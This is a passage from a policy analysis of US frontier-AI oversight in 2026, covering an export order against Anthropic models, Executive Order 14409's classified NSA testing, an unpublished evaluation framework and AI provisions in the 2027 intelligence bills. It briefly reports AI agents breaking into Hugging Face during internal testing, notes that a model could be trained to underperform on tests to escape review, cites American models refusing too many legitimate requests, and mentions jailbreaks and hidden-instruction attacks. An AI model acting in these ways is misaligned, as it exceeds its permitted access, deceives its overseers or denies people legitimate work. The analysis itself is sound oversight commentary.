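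CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, argued that the shutdown hurt network defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration.

On the public evidence, the government was right to worry about models with these abilities but had a weak case for this particular order. It could have issued a narrower one, such as requiring licenses for access to the weights or for customers with links to the countries listed in section 744.22. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could instead publish a temporary control for AI models above a certain technical threshold, so that every developer would know what concerned the government. This would be fairer, but it would not settle whether using a model over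 the internet is an export. The Remote Access Security Act would settle that more reliably than another letter.

Anthropic also wanted a statute. Its June 12 statement supported a government power to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, praised the company's cooperation and asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers had now seen that his bureau could restrict a model's spread if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Developers deciding whether to share a model with the government therefore have to consider that they might receive a letter like the one Anthropic received, even though no court has ruled that Commerce had the power to send it.

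## Executive Order 14409 and the classified test for AI models

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. The director of the NSA has the leading role and uses a classified test to help decide which models the order covers. The five-page order leaves most of the details to officials, who finished the rules by August and kept them secret.

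### What the order says

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a system with four parts:

- **Benchmarking.** A classified set of tests measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.
- **The threshold.** A model that scores high enough becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not say how high that is.
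- **Early access.** A developer may let the government use a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
- **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organizations that get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a period before public release. The public could therefore wait longer if those partners have the model to themselves for a while. But 30 days is a maximum, and an earlier draft allowed 90. The President publicly rejected that draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter limit because it would let developers take part without delaying their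 releases. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review might be too short to find the risks.

The order is vague about what the NSA's director has the final word on. It says that the director shall make "such a determination", but the preceding sentence mentions assessing models, setting the threshold and sharing the assessments with developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Republican Senator Budd, interprets the cited power as deciding when to share assessments. On the most literal reading, the director sets only the threshold, and the order doesn't say who decides whether a particular model meets it. In practice the director will probably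 do all of this, because the NSA will have the tests and the staff to run them.

The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials in the Defense Department. The Commerce Department is not on that list, although it has a say in the design of the wider system. The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing models for cyber risks.

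### How voluntary the system is

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security pointed out that the President could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without a statute, and the order cites none. It relies in general terms on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States".

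The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorizes, not the powers officials have under other laws. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June 12 export order a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. The export order did contradict the disclaimer's spirit, but Commerce had claimed to act under export law, which section 3 does not affect. A company that felt coerced could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, because the executive order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. The company would have to challenge whichever other power the government had used.

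The think tank is more convincing about how the export order changed the meaning of "voluntary". On June 26, two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news". OpenAI released the model more widely on July 9, after the administration approved. OpenAI was already discussing its models with officials and might have agreed to the limited release without any threat, but it made the decision knowing what had just happened to Anthropic.

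A company that declines to hand over its model can still have it designated a covered frontier model, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, has observed. The NSA could presumably test a released model by using it as any customer would. The order attaches no penalty to the designation, but Commerce could cite it in its next is-informed letter. The developer would then face a restriction based partly on a test it had never seen.

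### The secret threshold

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the tests themselves. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes most of the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and escape review.

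The threshold is harder to justify classifying. Suppose the NSA scores each model by how many of 50 publicly unknown software flaws it can find. Publishing the flaws would give attackers 50 ways into real systems. Publishing only that a model is covered once it finds 30 would reveal very little, since outsiders could not run the test. It would also let a developer whose model found 31 ask why a rival's model that found 34 was not covered.

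Nobody outside the government can currently make that comparison. The NSA may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require it to, and there is no appeal. Hickok adds that a developer's own engineers may not learn the result if they lack security clearances, and that most of the people who defend hospitals and power companies will not learn it either.

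The Federation of American Scientists worries more about mistakes than about unfairness. If one official both sets and applies the standard, nobody else with the right expertise can catch an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, review the evaluations before the agencies make the final decision. These centers have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The review would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window, and the centers would not be fully independent because they already work for the agencies they would be checking. Still, they could find a badly designed test without anyone having to publish it. The federation also proposes that the Commerce Department's standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would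 reveal nothing about the tests.

### The unpublished framework

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which sets the terms on which developers give the government access. Many people therefore expected to be able to read the framework. On August 3, a White House official announced that it was complete but said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

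The next day, officials went over the framework with a larger group than the three developers that had commented on the draft. The group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when the framework itself was discussed. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies did not know what the framework contained, and that it was unclear whether any allied government could become a trusted partner.

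People briefed on the meetings described some of the terms to Axios. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that log everyone who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release and said people from several offices would take part in the review.

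The framework covers only closed models, although the order does not distinguish them from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan noted that this limit leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those companies were unlikely to send their unreleased models to the NSA anyway, so the exemption matters more for American developers of open models. The Daily Signal (2026) reported that officials told the industry they might extend the framework to open models later.

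Another reported term is that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would cover companies' internal use of unreleased models, which would be significant because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during internal testing. But the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access, so the limit may apply to officials instead. The published text would show which reading is correct.

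The administration has given no detailed reason for withholding it. Some parts, such as where the government stores the models, could help a thief, but officials could remove those and publish the rest. Secrecy also works against the order's aim. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer, because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

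Officials had told companies to expect a public event in August to promote the framework. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy tried to get the testing framework through the Freedom of Information Act. It requested the text, the list of participants and the legal basis on August 7, and sued four agencies on September 1. The group states in its *Complaint* (2026) that it does not want the classified tests or thresholds. By mid-September the White House science office had released 132 pages, with nearly all of the content redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus,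 2026) includes pictures of pages covered in gray boxes. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Reports to Congress

Hickok criticized the order for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress, giving no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and leaving no way to obtain information through freedom of information requests.

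The first criticism is correct, and Hickok could have gone further. The order requires no report to Congress, classified or not, and does not even require the agencies to report back to the President. No one has to tell a legislator how many models the NSA has tested, how many it has designated, or whether any developer has refused to take part.

The text does not mention the GAO either, but this matters less because the GAO's power to review federal programs comes from statute. It can examine the new system on its own initiative or at the request of a committee with jurisdiction. Getting the records would be harder. The GAO cannot sue for records about activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and the NSA's involvement makes it easier for a President to designate the testing that way.

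The third criticism overstates the order's effect. The order does not mention freedom of information requests and could not repeal the Act. The classified tests are almost certainly exempt from disclosure, but the framework may not be. Still, Protect Democracy's experience suggests that Hickok was nearly right about the practical result.

Congress has some leverage over another part of the order, the clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate fixes for software flaws. The White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. Companies are more willing to share information about flaws because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from certain lawsuits when they do. Those protections were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended them, and a senior official said that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Legislators could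 have asked to see the program's terms before they voted on an extension. They have no similar leverage over the testing framework, because it does not depend on a law that expires.

### What the intelligence committees can obtain

Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", which includes the NSA's duty to keep the intelligence committees informed. The committees can therefore ask for much that the order doesn't require anyone to report. The NSA should have the tests, the threshold and the reasons for choosing it, each model's scores, and the list of designations. If a test showed that a model could break into classified networks, the director would probably have to report it without being asked.

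The order slightly helps a director who wants to argue that the tests are not an intelligence activity, because it presents the whole system as a way to make computers safer. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies only on existing appropriations, so the NSA may well need the committees' support to keep the program going.

The committees have a weaker claim to information about decisions made outside the NSA. If several offices review each model, as people briefed on the framework said, the NSA may hold only part of the record. The choice of trusted partners could rest largely on discussions in the White House, which the President might try to protect with executive privilege. The framework should be easier to get, because the NSA helped write it and it governs how the agency obtains models to test. A promise to keep a developer's information confidential would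 probably not defeat a committee's request, for the same reasons the Trade Secrets Act probably does not.

It is unclear how much of this the committees have asked for or received. Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the framework, but an outside group would not necessarily know about a closed briefing. Even if the committees have everything, they can't easily pass it on to the legislators who would have to write a law on testing.

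### CAISI's assessments

CAISI could have informed those legislators without any of these complications, because the Commerce Department had assigned it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. About a week after the President signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo, which relayed the story, named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

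The report relied on unnamed sources, but members of Congress from both parties took it seriously. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, called for the center to resume publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask why officials had blocked the assessments and why the White House had removed two of the center's leaders. He requested an answer by September 1 (Khanna, 2026). Both men were responding to the same news coverage, so their letters show concern but do not confirm the instruction.

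The Associated Press provided better evidence in November. It reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), added that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

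However, the center has continued some public work. The website of its parent institute, NIST, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and an item on the next version, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14, two months after the reported instruction. The center is also still asking for public comments on draft guidance on evaluating models, according to NIST. The most likely explanation is that officials stopped it from publishing assessments of American models but let at least some of its work on Chinese ones continue. Khanna's letter criticized the center for refusing to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content, which suggests that some of its work on Chinese AI was withheld too.

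Without a public report, Congress mainly loses convenience. Any committee that oversees the Commerce Department can still request an unclassified assessment, but it has to learn some other way that the assessment exists. Outside researchers have no such alternative. They could have used a public report to check CAISI's methods and perhaps judge from them how strict the NSA was being.

### The senators' letter

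On August 4, the day officials went over the framework with companies, Warner and four other Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff) sent their questions to the administration. They wrote to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, and the directors for science and cyber policy. They did not write to the NSA's director, whom Warner could question through the intelligence committee.

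The Office of Senator Mark Warner published the letter, which contains nine requests. The most important concern these matters:

- the standards for deciding that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability;
- the legal authority for restrictions, including whether the government will again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States;
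- which agencies and officials make the decisions, and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking;
- how a company can present technical evidence, respond to the government's findings and appeal;
- the legal basis for changes to a model that officials request informally while an export control is in prospect.

The last of these is probably the most searching. If officials say that a launch would go more smoothly with stronger safeguards, and the developer remembers what happened to Fable 5, the government may get those safeguards without an order that a court could review or a notice that a committee could read. The senators asked how the administration records such requests.

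They also worried that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic withdrew its models, which is suggestive but could have had other causes. Their stronger example is that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests.

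The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This would let companies and all 100 senators read the standards, the legal basis and the appeal process, and reserve the annex for material such as test results. A closed briefing for the intelligence committees could have covered the same topics, but the members could not have shared what they heard with the developers who need to follow the rules. The letter had no legal force, and whatever the officials replied, the framework remained unpublished well after the deadline.

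The senators wanted legislation as well as better answers. They wrote that a rigorous and predictable way to evaluate frontier models "requires a statutory framework", and asked the administration to work with Congress on one. They did not say whether it should make testing compulsory, which Warner had urged in June.

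## New reporting duties in the 2027 intelligence bills

Executive Order 14409 requires no report to Congress, but Congress can require one by law. Each year, the intelligence committees can write such a requirement into the intelligence authorization act, which sets spending limits for the country's 18 intelligence agencies and gives them new instructions. A member who learns something worrying in a closed session can put a rule about it into the bill without revealing what prompted it.

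Both committees included AI provisions in their bills for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The Senate committee approved its bill, S. 4615, by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, two weeks before the President signed the order and three weeks before Senator Warner publicly described the NSA's test of Mythos. Some committee members may already have known about the test by then. The House committee approved its bill by voice vote on July 20, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50 (2026).

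### From closed sessions to law

The process starts with the administration's budget request. In April the Director of National Intelligence disclosed a request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, the larger of the two intelligence budgets. Each committee then drafts a bill and amends it in a meeting called a markup. The House committee typically does most of this in private and then releases an unclassified version, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

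A committee can also give agencies instructions in the report that explains its bill. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate Intelligence Committee directs the Director of National Intelligence to count the people who got access to classified intelligence without the usual vetting, every year for five years. The bill itself contains no such requirement.

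Instructions of this kind are weaker than a statute. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court treated committee report language about spending as not legally binding on an agency. Agencies usually comply anyway, because the same committees will consider their next budget. Congress also tries to give the instructions more weight. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* for 2026 told the executive branch that it "shall comply with" all direction in both committees' reports. A court might not enforce that either, since the statement is not part of the act's text. A committee can put an important demand in both the bill and the report, as the Senate committee did with its request for intelligence assessments before exports of AI technology (section 709).

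### The classified schedule and annex

The public text of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), authorizes money for intelligence activities but gives almost no amounts. Section 102 provides that the amounts are "those specified in the classified Schedule of Authorizations" that accompanies the act. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A city does much the same when it votes to adopt a building code that an outside body wrote, which makes the code binding. Once the bill is enacted, the amounts in the classified schedule have "the legal status of public law", according to the committee's report.

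An official who spent more on an AI program than the schedule allowed, without following the procedures for moving money, could be breaking a law that the public cannot read.

The committee's report has a classified annex, which contains the schedule and can also contain instructions too sensitive to publish. Both chambers' appropriations committees and the President receive the annex, and any senator may read it under the intelligence committee's rules. The President passes the relevant parts of the schedule to the agencies, and may publish only the overall budget total and whatever else is required by law or needed to carry out the budget. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51* used the same wording about the schedule and annex a year earlier.

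Senator Wyden used "secret law" to mean a hidden interpretation of a public statute. The schedule is a less troubling kind of secret law because everyone can see that it exists and roughly what it does. It also cannot easily grant hidden powers. According to BillTrack50's summary, authorizing money under the House bill does not authorize any intelligence activity that the Constitution or other laws do not already allow. Money for testing frontier models would therefore not entitle the NSA to demand a model from an unwilling developer.

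But the annex can still signal Congress's support for an activity that few members know about. Five days before the markup, Wyden filed two amendments to the 2027 annex concerning activities that troubled him. The committee's chairman, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, ruled that he had missed the deadline. Wyden appealed, and the committee upheld the ruling by 9 votes to 8, with every Republican siding with Cotton. Wyden wrote that in more than 25 years on the committee, he could not recall it ever refusing to consider an amendment to the annex.

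Wyden and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, voted against the whole bill. They objected to the lack of debate and to "the activities themselves and their support in the classified annex". Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, cast the third vote against it but did not explain his vote in the committee's report. Wyden and Heinrich could not tell the public what the activities were, so outsiders cannot know whether they involve AI.

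### What earlier acts required

The committees have added AI rules to the annual act for several years. The 2023 act, as Congress later amended it, required the Director of National Intelligence to write policies on how agencies buy, test and use AI. PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, a summary of the law, lists minimum standards for evaluating models, rules on when to retrain or retire them, and tests for resistance to attack. The Director had to finish the policies by December 2024 and must review them every year. Agencies also keep inventories of how they use AI, under guidance the 2023 act called for.

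The 2025 act set out functions for the NSA's AI Security Center, which works on threats to and from AI systems. The 2026 act provided for chief AI officers and required agencies to share reusable AI systems and track how well their systems perform, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The act also banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app from national security systems.

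Most of these rules concern what agencies do internally, such as writing policies, keeping lists and appointing officials. S. 4615 would add more rules of this kind, but it would also require agencies to tell the committees much more.

### The reports in the Senate bill

| Section | What the committees would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| 702 | How agencies use AI in intelligence for lethal targeting | Once, within 180 days of enactment |
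| 705 | New uses of AI that agencies are considering | Within 90 days, then every 180 days until October 2032 |
| 707 and 708 | How agencies' AI could escalate a conflict by accident, and what happens when an enemy's AI meets their systems | One briefing on each, within 180 days or sooner |
| 710 | How the government decides whether to disclose flaws in AI systems, and flaws that AI finds | One report and one briefing, within 90 days |
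| 711 | Exceptions to a ban on models that have produced sexual images of children or of adults without consent | Within seven days of each exception |

Section 705 is the most ambitious of these. Under existing law, an agency must report a significant anticipated activity, but its own officials decide what is significant. Section 705 would largely replace that judgment with a check against the agency's inventory of AI uses. A use would count as novel if it was missing from the inventory, if it broke a restriction in the inventory, or if executive branch policy classed it as "high-impact". The Director of National Intelligence would have to report every novel use that any agency was considering for the coming year.

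Suppose an agency wanted a language model to decide which intercepted calls its analysts hear. The report would have to describe the software and hardware, the risks, any safeguards, the tests already done and the tests still needed. It would also have to state any expected rise in cost and whether the agencies could afford the remaining tests. A committee could then ask why the agency planned to start using the model before it had finished testing.

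The list-based definition would let officials argue that the call-sorting system was not new if the agency's inventory already contained a broad entry such as "language models for analysis". The executive branch also writes the definition of "high-impact" and can narrow it. Section 705 would not require an agency to wait for the committees' reaction, or even for the next report, before launching a new use. An agency that thought of a use in January and launched it in March might never have to mention it under this section, though the general duty to report significant activities would still apply.

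All of these reports would be classified, with no unclassified version. Secrecy is understandable for plans to use AI in spying, but roughly a dozen reports could be delivered over more than five years without anyone outside government learning even how many new uses they described.

Section 702 covers AI in intelligence that informs "targeting decisions with lethal effects". The Director would have 60 days to review the agencies' policies and 90 days to review every workflow that uses AI for this purpose. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, would study how and where in the process frontier models could introduce bias or errors. The committees' report would identify the AI tools, what each does, and whether a person must check its output before anyone else receives it. It would also cover whether agencies tell users about a tool's limits, such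 as the date when its training data ends. An analyst who did not know that date might trust a model's description of a building that had since become a school.

This report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, so the agencies could publish much of it if they chose. It would cover the intelligence agencies' part in targeting, but would not examine any particular strike or what military commanders do with the intelligence. Section 706 would require a prominent label on AI output that feeds into targeting intelligence, identifying the system, the task and an official to contact. If a strike went wrong, investigators could use the label to trace which system had contributed, provided that it had been kept at every step.

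### Flaws in AI and flaws that AI finds

Section 710 would require the NSA's director to evaluate whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process works for flaws in AI systems. Officials from several agencies use this process when a US agency discovers an unknown software flaw. Under rules dating from November 2017, they weigh whether to tell the vendor, who can then repair the flaw, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The bill's definition of AI flaws covers doctored inputs that fool a model, tampering with its training data, attacks on privacy, theft of the model, and ways around its safeguards.

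These flaws do not fit the process well. A vendor can often fix an ordinary programming error with one patch, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and each developer may only be able to make it less reliable. Jailbreaks could also be very numerous. The NSA's director would therefore have to tell the committees whether reviewing AI flaws through the process would overwhelm vendors with notices, and if so, how to manage the volume. If the process proved inadequate and the flaws raised questions of public interest, the director would have 30 days to set up a suitable one.

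The section 710 briefing instead covers flaws that AI systems discover in any software. Officials who decide case by case whether to disclose flaws may not keep up with efforts like Project Glasswing, whose partners found thousands. Faster discovery could also change the right decision, because keeping a flaw secret is less useful if an adversary's AI will probably find it next week than if an adversary is unlikely to find it for years. The bill would require the director to assess whether faster discovery and exploitation by outside attackers changes the case for disclosure.

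### A test-bed for unreleased models

Section 704 would give the AI Security Center the new job of running a research test-bed for people outside government. Companies and universities would use it at a subsidized price to study the security of AI systems, and other federal agencies would use it at cost. The test-bed could include commercial models not yet released, if the vendors consented.

The NSA's director would set the terms. For example, a university team might apply to study whether instructions hidden in a document can make a model leak its user's data. If a developer agreed to supply its next model, the team would run its attacks in the center's secure environment, presumably without receiving the weights. The NSA would then use the results to give developers voluntary guidance on protecting their models and on stopping foreign governments from using them for hacking, weapons design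 or surveillance. The bill presents this guidance as an incentive for developers to take part.

The director could limit what researchers publish "only to the extent necessary" to protect classified information or proprietary information about the models. Researchers could publish by default, so their work would be more open than the NSA's classified testing under Executive Order 14409.

Section 704 does not define "proprietary information," so it is unclear how much researchers could publish. If the team's attack worked in 40 of 100 attempts, the developer would have a fair case for hiding details of the model's design, and the team might agree to withhold the exact attack until the developer had a defense. But the developer might also argue that the figure of 40 was an unreleased test result and therefore proprietary. The bill does not specify who would decide, how quickly, or whether the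 team could publish once the model was on sale. The director would have to settle these questions in the terms of use. A developer that disliked the answers could keep its model out, so the terms will probably favor developers.

Other parts of section 704 are also loose. It sets no deadline for opening the test-bed and no public budget for the subsidy, although the classified schedule may contain one. It tells the director to use computing resources provided for in section 5.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Some of those resources outlived the order, including a National Science Foundation pilot that gives researchers computing power, but the citation of a revoked order suggests that the drafters reused older language.

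Section 704 would not require the NSA to report anything to Congress about the test-bed. The committees could ask for results, since the NSA would hold them, but nobody would have to tell them which developers had refused to supply a model. The section would give the NSA clear statutory authority to test an unreleased model alongside outside experts, but only if the developer agreed, so it would not address Warner's concern about a developer that built a dangerous model and would not share it.

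### The House committee's bill

The House bill's AI provisions lean more toward adopting the technology than the Senate's do. Rick Crawford of Arkansas, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said the bill had "a particularly strong focus on the global AI race". The committee listed a large increase in funding for agencies to use frontier models in intelligence and cyber work. Federal News Network found that the unclassified text gives no figure, so only people who can read the classified schedule know how large the increase is.

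The House text would establish a "chief AI officer of the intelligence community" in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who would be the Director's main adviser on AI and lead the agencies' common strategy. The position seems to exist in statute already, so the House bill would more likely strengthen it than create it. Federal News Network reported that the position is not in statute, but the 2026 act provided for chief AI officers, and section 703 of the Senate bill gives new tasks to the chief AI officer of the intelligence community as if the position already existed.

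It is less clear whether anyone currently serves as chief AI officer. A vacancy could undermine the Senate's provisions too, because Section 703 relies on the officer to review how agencies test AI and to set up a system for tracking security incidents involving AI. If nobody is doing the job, there may be no incident records for the committees to request.

The House committee also wants to "codify and expand" the AI Security Center's role, which already has a basis in law under the 2025 act, and to strengthen requirements to share information about AI threats and safety. The Senate bill's main provision on sharing is section 701, a pilot program for giving developers secret intelligence. The House committee's summary lists no counterpart to the Senate's regular reports on new uses of AI.

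The House bill has stricter budget requirements. According to the bill, a "significant" amount of intelligence funding does not appear in the documents that agencies send to the committees to justify their budgets, and only one intelligence agency has ever passed a financial audit without qualification. The bill would require agencies to report the "full, complete, and accurate cost, for each program, project, and activity". A spending limit in the schedule works only if the committees know what an agency is spending, and AI spending may be especially easy to miss because an agency can pay for it as part of a general computing contract.

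### The value of another report

The main argument for more reporting duties is that officials volunteer too little when they decide what matters. A fixed duty also produces a written record that a court can check, as one did with Defense Secretary Hegseth's notices about Anthropic. A duty to report can also force an agency to gather information it lacks. For example, the Director of National Intelligence may not know every place where AI enters the targeting process, and would have 90 days to find out.

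The argument against new reporting duties is that Congress already asks for more reports than agencies deliver or legislators use. Jason Crow, a Democrat from Colorado, won an amendment to the House bill that would withhold part of the Director's funding until Congress receives overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*. Short deadlines can also lead to superficial research. Under sections 707 and 708, researchers would have up to 90 days to begin studying how AI could cause accidental escalation or expose agencies to an enemy's AI, and would have to brief the committees within 180 days of enactment, so they might have only three months of results to present.

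Section 616 of the Senate bill would repeal or trim 18 older requirements, most of them for reports or briefings. The Senate Intelligence Committee called them "unnecessary, outdated, or duplicative". That is clearly true of some, such as the briefings on an innovation unit that another part of the bill would abolish. It is harder to understand why the bill would end a report on exemptions from cybersecurity requirements for national security systems. Those systems include the classified networks that Warner spoke about three weeks after the committee approved the repeal.

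Wyden called the whole bill "a dramatic retreat" from oversight, mainly because of other provisions. One would let the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence take up their posts without Senate confirmation. These lawyers advise on whether secret programs are legal, so the change would also affect AI programs.

Section 609 could also affect AI oversight. It would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Cotton and four other Republicans supported it because they wanted to stop agencies from working on purely domestic matters. But it would also make it slightly easier for an NSA director to argue that testing an American company's model is not an intelligence activity and so does not have to be reported. The argument would still be weak, because the reporting law uses the separate term "intelligence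 activities".

The overdue election reports and the list of repeals show that agencies deliver some reports late and that the committee no longer wants others, but not that reports go unread. Even an unread report can be useful later, if something goes wrong and investigators want to know what an agency had promised. The Senate committee also limited the added burden, since most of the new AI reports are due only once and section 705 expires in 2032. On balance the new duties look worth having, particularly those on targeting and software flaws, which cover specific questions that the agencies can answer.

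The AI title does not require reports on the tests of companies' models that the executive order set up after the Senate committee had finished its bill. One short annual report could cover the tests, the designations and any refusals by developers.

### Merger with the defense bill

Congress attached the intelligence acts for 2023 through 2026 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly military policy law that usually passes in December. It is doing the same for 2027, so neither chamber needs to pass its intelligence bill separately. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators agreed on, which is based on a bill the committee approved in June and one the House passed in July. The House Armed Services Committee released it the same day, as Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*.

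The intelligence act for 2027 is Division F of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Other divisions cover the State Department, water projects and forests. A legislator who dislikes an AI provision, or thinks it too weak, must therefore vote for or against the whole package.

This makes the intelligence act much more likely to pass, but it also gives negotiators a chance to drop parts of it. A year earlier, they left out the House committee's main reforms on open-source intelligence (intelligence from publicly available material). A reporting duty that a committee approved in May or July could therefore still be dropped before the final vote. When the negotiators released their text, both chambers still had to pass it and the President had to sign it.

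## Sharing secret intelligence with AI companies

In the disputes over Mythos and Fable, a company knew what its model could do and the government wanted to find out. Intelligence agencies also hold secrets that AI companies could use, such as which foreign spy service controls a suspicious group of customer accounts. The CIA has reportedly begun to brief American developers on China's AI work. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 would have the NSA run a separate intelligence-sharing program, with rules on how companies may use the information.

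### The July hearing on foreign spying

On July 21, 2026, the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing on how threats to the United States had changed in the 25 years since the September 11 attacks. Spying on AI companies was one theme, along with drones, cyberattacks and foreign influence campaigns. The four witnesses, all from outside the government, were H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term; Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush; Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI; and Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

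Cilluffo told the committee that China's main civilian spy service would now be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). McMaster said American counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, had fallen far behind because counterterrorism drew resources away after 2001. Jones added that many state governments were poorly equipped to notice Chinese spying. Defense One also reported that the White House had told security agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence effort for it, although it had set one up for quantum technology.

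The witnesses mostly wanted more attention and resources for counterintelligence, and asked for few new powers. In his written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, Jones urged Congress to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which had let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad until it lapsed on June 12. He also wanted stronger laws against foreign agents, and a wider mandate for the task forces and "fusion centers" in which federal and local officers work together on terrorism. These measures might help catch a spy inside an AI company, but Jones did not design them for that purpose.

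Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called for stronger partnerships with private companies. He also warned against copying the "surveillance architectures" of authoritarian governments (the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026).

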